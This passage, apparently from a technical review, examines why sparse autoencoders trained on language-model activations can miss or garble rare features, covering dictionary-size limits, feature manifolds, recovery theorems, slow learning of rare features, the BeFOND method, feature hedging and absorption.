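The feature may have appeared in the sample without getting a latent. In the earlier example, blue would appear 80,000 times in 8 billion tokens, but leaving it out would hardly change the average error. Training assigns latents where they reduce the error most. According to *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), this can mean giving many latents to different parts of one common feature at the expense of rarer ones. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that narrower sparse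 autoencoders completely miss some features that wider ones capture.

Even when a rare feature has a latent, the latent may represent it badly. Lieberum and colleagues trained in batches of 4,096 tokens, so a run over 8 billion tokens makes about two million updates, and a feature that appears eight times contributes to at most eight of them. That is very few from which to learn the latent's direction and threshold. The few examples may also have too much in common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, training on reconstruction cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if a certain poison appears in the sample only in court reports, one latent may represent both the poison and the legal language, and respond weakly or not at all when the poison comes up in a recipe.

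Finally, the dictionary may have a good latent that nobody recognises. Researchers usually label a latent by collecting the passages on which it is most active and asking a strong language model to summarise what they share, as *Qwen-Scope* describes. McDougall and colleagues also test whether a model can use the summary to pick out passages on which the latent is active. Both steps require passages that activate the latent. To measure how often their latents are active, McDougall and colleagues used 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens. A latent that is active on one token in a billion has a 5% chance of being active anywhere in a set of this size. Otherwise, it looks the same as a dead latent, and there are no passages from which to label it.

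McDougall and colleagues found that less frequent latents tend to be slightly easier to interpret, but a latent with no examples cannot get an interpretability score. A label can also be wrong when there are only a few examples. If the five passages available for a latent all come from chemistry lessons, "chemistry lessons" is a reasonable label, even if the latent actually responds to instructions for making something toxic. Researchers can do without labels by recording which latents are active on an example of a behaviour, as He and colleagues did for refusal, but only if someone can already demonstrate the behaviour.

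## Limited dictionary size and the loss of rare features

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary has a limited number of latents, so it can omit a rare feature that appears thousands of times in the sample. Even if training were perfect, a dictionary with too few latents would omit some rare features. Every dictionary for a language model probably has this shortage. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) expect such dictionaries always to have fewer latents than the model has features, so in *SynthSAEBench* they recommend testing dictionaries of 4,096 latents on artificial data with 16,384 features.

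### Dividing latents among features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath treat the shortage as an allocation problem in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. An autoencoder has $m$ latents to divide among the features. Feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of inputs, and $L_i(n)$ is the average loss it causes when active if the autoencoder makes the best use of $n$ latents for it. The total loss is then

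$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = m.$$

This formula follows from the usual loss under three assumptions: each latent is active only when one particular feature is active, its direction lies within that feature's space, and the spaces of different features are at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared error then splits into one part for each active feature. The sparsity penalty splits in the same way because each latent belongs to a single feature. A feature adds nothing to the loss on inputs where it is absent, so averaging over inputs multiplies its part by $p_i$. The right-angle assumption conflicts with superposition, but Michaud and colleagues say they accept it for convenience.

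The simplest features are either absent or present with strength 1. Such a feature causes a squared error of 1 whenever it appears without a latent. One latent removes the error and costs a penalty of $\lambda$ instead, and further latents bring no benefit. (This ignores the small effect of shrinkage.) Giving feature $i$ a latent therefore lowers the total loss by

$$p_i\,(1-\lambda).$$

Since $1-\lambda$ is the same for every feature, the best dictionary of $m$ latents covers the $m$ most frequent features and omits the rest. Widening the dictionary adds features in order of frequency, which is roughly what Templeton and colleagues observed in Claude 3 Sonnet.

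Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-s}$, where $s$ is the frequency exponent. If a dictionary of $m$ latents holds the $m$ most common features, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to $m^{-s}$. Reaching features that are a thousand times rarer then takes a thousand times as many latents if $s = 1$, and a hundred times as many if $s = 1.5$.

For $s$ above 1, the loss from the omitted features falls in proportion to $m^{-(s-1)}$. This agrees with the smooth curves researchers get when they train wider and wider autoencoders. But a smooth curve only shows that the omitted features contribute less to the average loss. With $s = 1.5$, a dictionary ten times as wide cuts this part of the loss by about two thirds but still omits infinitely many features in the model's tail.

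### Rarity, strength and the sparsity penalty

When the number of latents is limited, a rare feature is left out because using the same latent for a more common feature reduces the loss more. The sparsity penalty does not exclude rare features by itself, since it applies only when a latent is active. A latent that is active on one input in a billion incurs the penalty only on that input, and reduces the error equally often. The frequency $p$ multiplies both the benefit and the penalty, so the net benefit $p(1-\lambda)$ stays positive however small $p$ becomes. With unlimited latents, the best dictionary would therefore include every on-off feature.

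A feature's strength can change the order. If a feature has strength $a$ when it is active, leaving it out causes a squared error of $a^2$. With a penalty on the number of active latents, the gain from covering it is

$$p\,(a^2-\lambda).$$

The table gives this gain for four invented features, with $\lambda = 0.2$.

| Frequency | Strength | Reduction in loss from one latent |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 | 0.0000008 |
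| One in a million | 10 | 0.0000998 |
| One in 10,000 | 1 | 0.0000800 |
| One in 10 | 0.4 | −0.0040000 |

Giving a latent to the strong feature in the second row reduces the loss more than giving one to the feature in the third row, even though the strong feature is a hundred times rarer. The feature in the last row is very common but so weak that covering it would increase the loss. An autoencoder can therefore miss a feature because it is too weak to justify the penalty or because it is too rare to get one of the limited number of latents. A feature that leads to dangerous behaviour could be both weak and rare, since the loss doesn't measure how the network's later layers use a direction.

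*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that rare, strong features can even have too much of an advantage. BatchTopK keeps only the highest readings across a whole batch, so a latent with a few very high readings can displace others that are weaker but active more often. The paper's alternative scores each latent over the whole batch, for instance by summing its squared readings, and then applies BatchTopK only to the highest-scoring latents. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, this produced two to three times as many latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens. The selected latents were also better at detecting known concepts, but reconstruction error rose modestly.

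This filter removes rare latents from the competition, but someone looking for rare dangers would want the opposite. The evidence for crowding-out is also incomplete. Oozeer and colleagues built artificial data to separate the effects of frequency and strength, but their new autoencoders trained poorly on it. They also had not yet measured which features each method recovered.

### Features that take up many latents

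Some features vary continuously and need more than one dimension. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that ages, temperatures, days and colours lie along curves or curved surfaces in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Moving an activation from the usual position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly. Researchers call these curves and surfaces feature manifolds.

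The simplest manifold is a circle. Four latents that point right, up, left and down can rebuild every point on it. But for a point halfway between right and up, two latents must be active at about 0.71 each, which gives an L1 penalty of $1.41\lambda$. A single latent in that direction would incur a penalty of only $\lambda$. Extra latents can therefore lower the loss even when the reconstruction is already good. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on a circle and found that each latent covered its own arc, an arrangement called tiling. The loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents covered the circle.

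Tiling matters for rare features because a common feature can make better use of its tenth latent than a rare feature can of its first. Take a manifold with a frequency of 0.1 whose loss with $n$ latents is $n^{-0.5}$, and an on-off feature with a frequency of 0.001. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the rare feature's first latent lowers the total loss by 0.001. When the manifold already has $n$ latents, one more lowers the loss by

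$$0.1\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\right).$$

| Next latent | Reduction in total loss |
|---|---|
| Manifold's 2nd | 0.0293 |
| Manifold's 5th | 0.0053 |
| Manifold's 10th | 0.0017 |
| Manifold's 14th | 0.00101 |
| Rare feature's 1st | 0.00100 |
| Manifold's 15th | 0.00091 |

The manifold gets 14 latents before the rare feature gets one. If the rare feature had a frequency of one in a million, the manifold would get about 1,360 latents first, and at a frequency of one in a billion it would get about 136,000.

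The same reasoning gives the result for a whole population of features. Suppose that every feature has the loss $n^{-\beta}$ and that frequencies fall as $i^{-s}$. In the best allocation, an additional latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes, so $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is equal for all features that have latents. This gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-s/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $s$ is less than $1+\beta$, the allocation falls slowly enough that most latents go to the long tail of less common features, and the number of features covered grows in proportion to the width. If $s$ is greater than $1+\beta$, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes, and the number of features covered grows only as $m^{(1+\beta)/s}$. With $s = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents cover only five times as many features. Reaching features a thousand times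 rarer takes about 720 times as many latents, compared with 100 times when all features are on-off.

A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with $s = 1.5$ in which the most common feature was a manifold with a slowly falling loss and all the others were on-off. The best dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, because 97 million of the latents went to the manifold.

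They doubt that real networks behave like this, but could not confirm it because the true values of $s$ and $\beta$ are unknown. To estimate $s$, they measured how latent frequencies decline in two Gemma Scope dictionaries and found exponents of 0.74 and 0.57. They read these as values of $s-1$, which would put $s$ at about 1.7 or 1.6. Under their own formula, though, the exponents are estimates of $s$, and with $s$ below 1 the common features could not take over for any positive $\beta$. Latent frequencies are also an uncertain guide to feature frequencies, because tiling and absorption change how often latents are active. A more speculative estimate, based on how quickly language models improve with size, puts $s$ between 1.07 and 1.34.

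The value of $\beta$ depends on the manifold's shape. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point is equally far from the centre, the loss fell slowly ($\beta$ was about 0.05) and was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the distance from the centre varied, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. This is probably because a latent whose threshold restricts it to a narrow arc at one strength is active over a wider arc at a higher strength, so it can no longer specialise. Features in real networks vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument against the pessimistic case. Heavy tiling should also produce many latents with nearly identical directions, but they did not find this in Gemma Scope.

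Bhalla and colleagues found milder waste in Llama 3.1 8B, where dictionaries divide some parts of a manifold more finely than necessary and cover other parts with several redundant latents. They did not measure whether the dictionaries miss rare features as a result. By contrast, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reproduced a circle of 366 calendar dates from just 12 latents in a dictionary of 131,072. They chose the 12 by inspection, so other latents may respond to dates too, but a manifold evidently doesn't need thousands of latents to keep its shape.

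### A guarantee for common features

The allocation model assumes that latents match features and then determines which features get one. Peng and colleagues instead proved, under certain conditions, that a dictionary with a low enough loss must contain latents that match the most common features. They call the network's true features atoms. Let $T(m)$ be the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the $m$-th most common. Their "recovery principle" is that a dictionary of $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ whenever

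$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

Recovery means that one latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same inputs. The constant $C$ depends on how close this match has to be, but not on the width or the total number of atoms. An atom is recovered if it is sufficiently more common than all the atoms beyond the $m$-th combined.

The theorem has several conditions:

- Every activation is exactly a sum of $K$ atoms with positive strengths.
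- No combination of up to $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling out, as red, green and blue did in the earlier example. This applies to the atoms and to the learned dictionary.
- The strengths of the active atoms vary freely, so that no combination of strengths is impossible or overwhelmingly likely.
- Whenever one atom is active, any other given atom is absent at least a fixed share of the time.
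- The autoencoder uses at most $K$ latents per input, and its average error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its width.

The theorem is about the average error over all inputs, not over a sample, so it guarantees nothing about features missing from a real sample.

The proof starts from a dictionary that contains the $m$ most common atoms. This dictionary makes errors only when a rarer atom is active, so its average squared error is at most $K\,T(m)$. The learned dictionary's error can be larger by at most a constant factor. If atom $i$'s frequency is much larger than this error bound, the learned dictionary must accurately reconstruct most inputs that contain the atom, because otherwise its average error would exceed the bound.

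When the dictionary reconstructs a set of $K$ atoms well, it could still use different latents for different strengths of those atoms. But similar activations require similar codes, because directions cannot nearly cancel. So there must be a region in which the dictionary always uses the same $K$ latents, and these latents span nearly the same space as the $K$ atoms.

The last step is to separate the atoms from one another. Atom $i$ is the only atom common to all the well-rebuilt sets that contain it, because no other atom always accompanies it. The corresponding sets of latents therefore share exactly one latent, whose direction must be close to that of atom $i$. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and verified them in Lean, a proof checker.

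For a power law with $s$ above 1, $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $m^{-(s-1)}$, and the condition holds for a number of atoms proportional to

$$m^{\,1-1/s}.$$

The table gives the results for a dictionary of one million latents, leaving out the constant factor. Under the allocation model with on-off features, the same dictionary would cover a million features in every row.

| Frequency exponent $s$ | Atoms with guaranteed recovery |
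|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 |

The guaranteed share is tiny and shrinks as the dictionary grows. For $s$ of 1 or less, the power-law guarantee does not apply. But the recovery principle is a sufficient but not necessary condition, so an atom that does not meet it may still get a good latent. The theorem therefore cannot show that any particular rare feature is missing.

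In simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share of atoms than the theorem guarantees. Peng and colleagues generated 512-dimensional activations, each the sum of 8 atoms out of 4,096, and trained TopK autoencoders of various widths on about a billion examples. At $s = 1.6$, the formula gives only about 17 atoms for a dictionary of 2,048 latents, before the constant factor. Yet at every width they tried, at least 93% of a dictionary's latents had a counterpart with similar activity in every wider dictionary. Even the rarest atoms appeared thousands of times in this data, so the simulations tested the effect of having too few latents, but not of having too few examples.

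These autoencoders had the advantage of activating exactly as many latents as there were active atoms. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, obtained a much worse result with a sparsity penalty and features that tended to occur together. None of 200 training runs recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned directions were typically far from the true ones, and about ten times as many latents were active as there were features. The recovery principle doesn't cover codes this dense, but the result undermines the allocation model's assumption that training finds the best use of the available latents.

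### Tests on two embedding models

Nobody has a list of a real network's atoms to check the theory against, so Peng and colleagues tested three of its consequences. They used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, instead of one for each token. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the vectors from about 90 million texts.

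If wider dictionaries keep the most common atoms and add rarer ones, many latents in a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of latents for the Google model and 69% for the Nvidia model had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. At 32,768 latents, the shares fell to 48% and 39%. This is partly due to chance. For the Google model, just 54% of latents had matches between two dictionaries of this width that differed only in their random starting points.

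Latents that activated more often were more likely to persist. In the dictionaries with 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen persistent latent activated more often than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80% to 92% of comparisons. This is what one would expect if dictionaries reliably recover only the common atoms.

The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the atoms that are common in both. The researchers compared dictionaries trained on five collections, including one based on Wikipedia and another that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in the other dictionary. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the share was at most 15% and usually about 1%. Latents that were frequent in both collections were again much more likely to have a match. But many latents had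 no match, so much of what a dictionary contains still depends on the texts used to train it.

The remaining prediction concerns parent and child features, such as "begins with a" and "begins with ab". A child never occurs without its parent, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions, but Peng and colleagues proved a version that covers this case. It implies that a wide enough dictionary has latents for both. They tested this on the first letters of words, cities with their countries and continents, and the classification of species. For each category, they chose the latent that best identified its members and scored it on separate examples. Average scores were highest in the two widest dictionaries at every level of all three hierarchies.

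These tests support the theory for fairly common features, but they do not cover the rarer features that matter most for catastrophic inputs. Every category in the hierarchy tests had at least 100 examples, and a feature that occurs in one text in a billion would probably be absent from the 90 million training texts.

### Merged features in small dictionaries

A dictionary with too few latents may also combine several features in one latent. In the dictionary with 4,096 latents for the Google model, Peng and colleagues found a latent that responded to the word "transform", electrical transformers, rotations in geometry and the Transformers films. The widest dictionary had separate latents for these subjects. The mixed latent's direction was close to a weighted sum of the separate latents' directions, with the largest weight on the one for the general idea of transforming.

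Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, explain why the reconstruction loss favours such mixtures. Suppose that 30% of texts are about music other than jazz, 10% are about jazz, and jazz texts activate both a music feature and a jazz feature. Both have strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. The dictionary has one latent for the two. If the latent points exactly along the music direction, it rebuilds the ordinary music texts perfectly but leaves a squared error of 1 on every jazz text, for an average of 0.1. Suppose instead that it tilts towards jazz, with a jazz component 0.3 times as large as the music component. The error on ordinary music texts rises to about 0.08, while the error on jazz texts drops to about 0.45. The average is then

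$$0.3 \times 0.08 + 0.1 \times 0.45 \approx 0.07.$$

The mixed latent gives a lower loss than the pure one, although it matches neither feature. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, because jazz never occurs without music, so the mixed latent is active no more often than the pure one. If the two features merely tend to occur together, a strong enough penalty can keep the latent pure. If they occur together less often than chance, the latent may include a negative amount of the feature that lacks its own latent.

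With two child features, the effect depends on the number of latents. A dictionary with only one latent to represent pets, cats and dogs would mix all three. With two latents, the best choice is one for "pet and cat" and another for "pet and dog", so no latent is active for pets in general. With three latents, each feature can have its own.

Peng and colleagues observed this pattern with words that begin with "a". At 512 latents, one latent detected 96% of words beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". At 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" detected only 24% and 34% of them, because other latents detected those words instead. At 131,072 latents, a general latent again detected 95% and 93%, and separate latents detected the two-letter beginnings. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed 128 active latents per text, as many as the largest had. A limit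 on active latents can therefore cause the same loss of general features as a small dictionary.

Merging can also be measured in language models. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and continued the training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that had no latent of their own, those parts should move to the new latents. The old latents' directions shifted along the new ones by more than chance would explain. The shift was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536.

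Merging does little to preserve rare features. In the music example, a quarter of the music texts are about jazz, which is enough to tilt the latent noticeably. If only one music text in 400 were about jazz, the best jazz component would be 0.0025 times the music component. The latent would then look like a pure music latent, and a researcher couldn't tell from its direction that the network also had a jazz feature.

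## Slow and mistaken learning of rare features during training

The recovery principle applies to dictionaries whose loss is close to the lowest possible. Training can reach such a low loss and still leave rare features half learned, because they contribute so little to the loss. This can happen even when a feature appears thousands of times in the sample and the dictionary has a latent available for it.

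### How frequency affects the speed of learning

Suppose that one update removes a tenth of the error in a latent's direction if its feature is active on every input. Training averages the gradient over a batch, and inputs without the feature add nothing to that average. For a feature of frequency $p$, the average gradient is therefore only $p$ times as large, and one update removes $0.1p$ of the error. After $n$ updates, the remaining share is

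$$(1-0.1p)^n \approx e^{-0.1pn}.$$

The error for a feature that is active on one input in ten halves in about 69 updates. For a feature active on one input in a million, halving the error takes 6.9 million updates. A run of two million updates, about the length of the main Gemma Scope runs, would leave 82% of the rare feature's error, even though the feature would have appeared about 8,000 times. A much higher learning rate would not solve this, because it would make the directions of the most common features overshoot and become unstable.

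Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, extend this calculation to $K$ latents that learn at the same time. Their theorem describes the training of the dictionary on one batch, with the estimates of which latents are active held fixed. Let $W$ be the dictionary, $W^*$ the best dictionary for that batch and $\eta$ the learning rate. Let $E$ be a table whose entry $E_{ij}$ is the average probability that latents $i$ and $j$ are both active, so that its diagonal holds the frequencies. Plain gradient descent on the squared error then changes the dictionary at the rate

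$$\dot W = -\eta\,(W-W^*)\,E.$$

The error shrinks at different speeds for different combinations of latents. The slowest combination takes at least $p_{\max}/p_{\min}$ times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-s}$, then $p_{\max}/p_{\min} = K^s$.

Most sparse autoencoders use Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. This only partly offsets the slow learning of rare features. A rare feature's gradient is zero on most batches and large on a few, so its average is proportional to $p$ while its typical size is proportional to $\sqrt{p}$. Dividing the average by the typical size gives a learning speed proportional to $\sqrt{p}$. Vafaii and colleagues prove a matching bound of $K^{s/2}$ for a simplified Adam, assuming that the correct codes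 are known, the features are independent and the divisors are fixed at their expected values for the best dictionary.

| Features $K$ | Frequency exponent $s$ | Slowest relative to fastest, plain gradient descent | Slowest relative to fastest, frozen Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.5 | at least 128 times | at least 11 times |
| 16,384 | 1 | at least 16,384 times | at least 128 times |
| 16,384 | 1.5 | at least 2.1 million times | at least 1,448 times |
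| 1 million | 1 | at least 1 million times | at least 1,000 times |
| 1 million | 1.5 | at least 1 billion times | at least 32,000 times |

These are lower bounds because features that occur together slow learning further. If two features are each active on 10% of inputs and occur together on 9%, gradient descent learns the sum of their directions 19 times as fast as the difference between them, although the two features are equally common. Gradient descent is therefore slow to separate a rare feature from one it nearly always accompanies.

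The theorem leaves out the encoder. In an ordinary autoencoder, a latent also has to respond to its feature before its direction can improve, and early in training it may respond to something else. Real training could therefore be slower than the bounds imply. But the theorem doesn't specify how long training has to be, and a long enough run can learn even the slowest combination.

### Dividing out the frequency

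The remedy that Vafaii and colleagues propose is the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probability distribution that the model describes. The Fisher matrix gives this measure. Turning the direction of a latent that is seldom active hardly changes the distribution, so the method can take a larger step in that direction. For the dictionary, the calculation reduces to multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $E_p$, a table like $E$ that holds the model's own current expectation of how often latents are active, alone and together:

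$$\dot W = -\eta\,(W-W^*)\,E\,E_p^{-1}.$$

If the expectation is correct, $E_p = E$ and the two tables cancel, so every direction improves at the same rate $\eta$, whether its feature is active on 40% of inputs or on one in 2,000. If the expectation is only within 10% of the truth for every combination of latents, learning speeds differ from $\eta$ by at most 10%.

A tilted loss changes the objective by giving more weight to the examples with the largest error. The Fisher matrix does not change the best dictionary $W^*$, only how quickly training approaches it. If the best dictionary of a given width omits a rare feature, faster learning will not add it.

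### Explaining away

Learning a rare feature faster also depends on detecting when it is present. Suppose that a feature active on one input in 2,000 overlaps with one active on 40% of inputs, and that the common feature wrongly activates the rare feature's latent on 1% of the inputs where the common feature is active. The latent would then be active by mistake on 0.4% of inputs and correctly on at most 0.05%. With at least eight false activations for every true one, most updates would pull the latent's direction towards the common feature.

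Vafaii and colleagues call their method BeFOND. It has no encoder. Each latent is either on or off, and the method estimates the probability $r_i$ that it is on by repeated correction. Leaving aside how likely the feature was beforehand, and with noise of unit variance, the evidence for feature $i$ is

$$f_i\cdot x \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|f_i\|^2 \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i}(f_i\cdot f_j)\,r_j.$$

The first term is the ordinary reading, and the second is a fixed offset. The sum removes whatever the other features account for. In the earlier colour example, red and green together gave readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1 for red, green and blue. Subtracting each colour's overlaps with the other colours present gives the true values, 1, 1 and 0.

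This correction is called explaining away, and Vafaii and colleagues illustrate it with a wet lawn. Rain wets the lawn and the roof, a sprinkler wets only the lawn, and each has a 10% chance beforehand. If the lawn is wet and the roof gives no clear evidence, the exact probability of each is 29%. If the roof is wet too, rain rises to 96% and the sprinkler falls to 3%, although the lawn is just as wet. BeFOND gives the sprinkler 23% in the first case and 2% in the second. The best encoder that computes each probability from a single weighted sum of the inputs gives 14% and 6%.

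They also prove that no encoder of this kind can give the exact probabilities when a feature's direction overlaps with another's without being parallel to it. The proof covers ReLU, JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders, and BatchTopK once it uses a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK, because whether one latent is active there depends on the readings of all the others.

### Tests on data with known features

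We can check whether a method has learned a feature only if we know what the features are. SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 known features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. About 34 features are active in an average sample. The most common is active in about 40% of samples and the rarest in about one in 2,000. Hierarchies contain 10,880 of the features. In these, a child feature can be active only when its parent is, and at most one child of each parent is active at a time. Random correlations among all the features add further dependencies.

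Ordinary classifiers trained on the correct answers detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.97, so good detectors are possible for most of these features. F1 combines precision (the share of a detector's activations that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's appearances that it detects), and a perfect detector scores 1. The best sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents, a Matryoshka design, reached about 0.88. The data are sums of directions, as sparse autoencoders assume, so the gap cannot come from features that violate this assumption.

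Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents, one for each feature, on about 200 million samples. In the table below, recovery is the average cosine similarity between the true directions and the latents matched to them, where 1 is a perfect match. The last score covers the rarest quarter of the features. Each of the first seven rows is an average of three runs. The modified versions are single runs with a decaying learning rate, a different sparsity level and extra measures against dead latents.

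| Method | Recovery | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 149 |
| Iterative inference with Adam | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 570 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | fewer than 1 |
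| BatchTopK, modified | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 495 |

BeFOND scores best on every measure and leads the next best method by about 0.1 on the rarest quarter of features. But the modifications alone raised JumpReLU's score on that quarter from 0.19 to 0.73 and Matryoshka's from 0.41 to 0.85, so dead latents and poor settings explain much of the original failure. Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to reconstruct what the earlier ones left over, even detected rare features slightly better than the average feature, without any correction for frequency. With frequencies that span a factor of 800, the theorem's bound for frozen Adam is only about 28, and the baselines had nearly 200,000 updates to learn the rare features.

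Separate experiments give more direct evidence for each half of the method, learning and inference. With natural gradients for both, BeFOND reached an F1 score of 0.28 on the rarest quarter of features after 1,000 updates. Versions that used ordinary gradients for the dictionary scored lower even after 100,000 updates, but the researchers tuned each version separately, so the versions differed in more than the type of gradient. To test inference, they removed the terms through which latents suppress one another. With 4,096 latents and the features compressed into 256 dimensions, this reduced recovery from 0.69 to 0.28.

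The ranking may depend on dictionary width. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests with 4,096 latents, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the data best but matched the true features poorly. When they increased the overlap between features, its reconstruction improved, but it matched the features less well. A more flexible way of choosing latents can lower the error by exploiting accidental overlaps, without finding any features.

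The benchmark's rare features are also common compared with dangerous inputs. A feature active on one sample in 2,000 appears about 100,000 times in 200 million samples. BeFOND was already ahead after 1,000 updates, and by then each of the rarest features had appeared about a thousand times.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on a real language model by measuring how well a single latent separates the two classes in each of 113 labelled classification tasks. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND matched the Gemma Scope dictionary of the same width after about 6 million tokens, compared with the 8 billion used for Gemma Scope. After 50 million tokens, BeFOND's average accuracy was 78.9%, against 77.4% for Gemma Scope. Its lead was larger, at 0.83 to 0.76, on a test that changes one attribute of an entity in the model's activations and checks that the others stay the same.

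The new learning rule accounts for only part of the more than thousandfold saving in tokens. The researchers first used statistics from 500 million tokens to rescale the activations so that they varied equally in every direction. An ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder trained on the same rescaled activations reached 77.3% with 50 million tokens, so it also nearly matched Gemma Scope with 1/160 of the training data.

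BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK to train on each token. At the largest width, the first million tokens took 989 seconds on eight Nvidia H200 processors, compared with 70 seconds for BatchTopK. At that rate, training BeFOND on the 6 million tokens with which it matched Gemma Scope takes as long as training BatchTopK on about 85 million. BeFOND therefore saves data but not computing time at this level of accuracy. Saving data could still be worthwhile for rare features, for which data are scarce.

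The accuracy test does not show whether BeFOND learned rare features in Gemma. Each of its 113 tasks requires enough labelled examples to train and test a classifier. In 6 million tokens, a feature that occurs once per million tokens appears about six times, and one that occurs once per billion has a 0.6% chance of appearing.

### Feature absorption

The loss can also reward mistakes, which longer training won't correct. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example. The word "short" begins with S, so a faithful dictionary would use two latents for it, one for the word and one for the initial letter. But the autoencoder can add the "begins with S" direction to the latent for "short" and switch off the initial-letter latent for that word. If the two directions are at right angles and each feature has strength 1, the reconstruction is just as good,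 while the L1 penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to $1.41\lambda$. A penalty on the number of active latents falls from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$, and in a TopK autoencoder the change lets another latent be active instead.

They reproduced this with four artificial features and four latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all of them. They then made one feature (the child, active on 5% of inputs) occur only together with another (the parent, active on 25%). The parent's latent learned to respond to the parent only when the child was absent, and the child's latent learned the sum of both features' directions.

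One Gemma Scope dictionary had a latent that detected words beginning with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. This latent contained only about a fifth as much of the "begins with S" direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "begins with S" part from this latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, which confirms that it was carrying that information. They found absorption in every one of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

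An investigator who monitors a general latent for fraud could therefore miss a particular kind of fraud that has its own latent. If that kind makes up one in a thousand cases of fraud, missing it lowers the general latent's recall by only 0.1 percentage points, which would be hard to notice. The examples on which the general latent is most active would still all be about fraud, so its label would look right.

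Absorption does not affect the rarest features in this way, because a specific feature must have its own latent before it can absorb anything. A kind of fraud too rare to have its own latent may still activate the general fraud latent. Widening the dictionary can give this kind of fraud its own latent and stop the general one from activating on it. The dictionary still represents this kind of fraud, but only someone who looks at the new latent will find it.

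Sparsity can also merge features that are not in a hierarchy. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Such merging weakens the earlier point that a dictionary will have good latents for the common parts of a rare combination. A dictionary with latents for red triangles and blue squares, but none for individual colours or shapes, cannot represent a blue triangle well.

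### Too few active latents

L0, the number of latents that may be active on an input, matters as much as the number of latents in the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features actually active on an input, and that setting it lower corrupts the dictionary. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a free choice between sparser codes and better reconstruction.

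Suppose four in five mentions of a poison are in court reports and the rest are in recipes. The features for the poison and for legal language are at right angles, each has strength 1, and the dictionary has a latent for each. If only one latent can be active at a time, a correct dictionary omits one of the two features in every court report that mentions the poison, so the average squared error over all mentions is 0.8. If the poison's latent instead combines the poison feature with 0.88 times the legal feature, the average error falls to 0.09.

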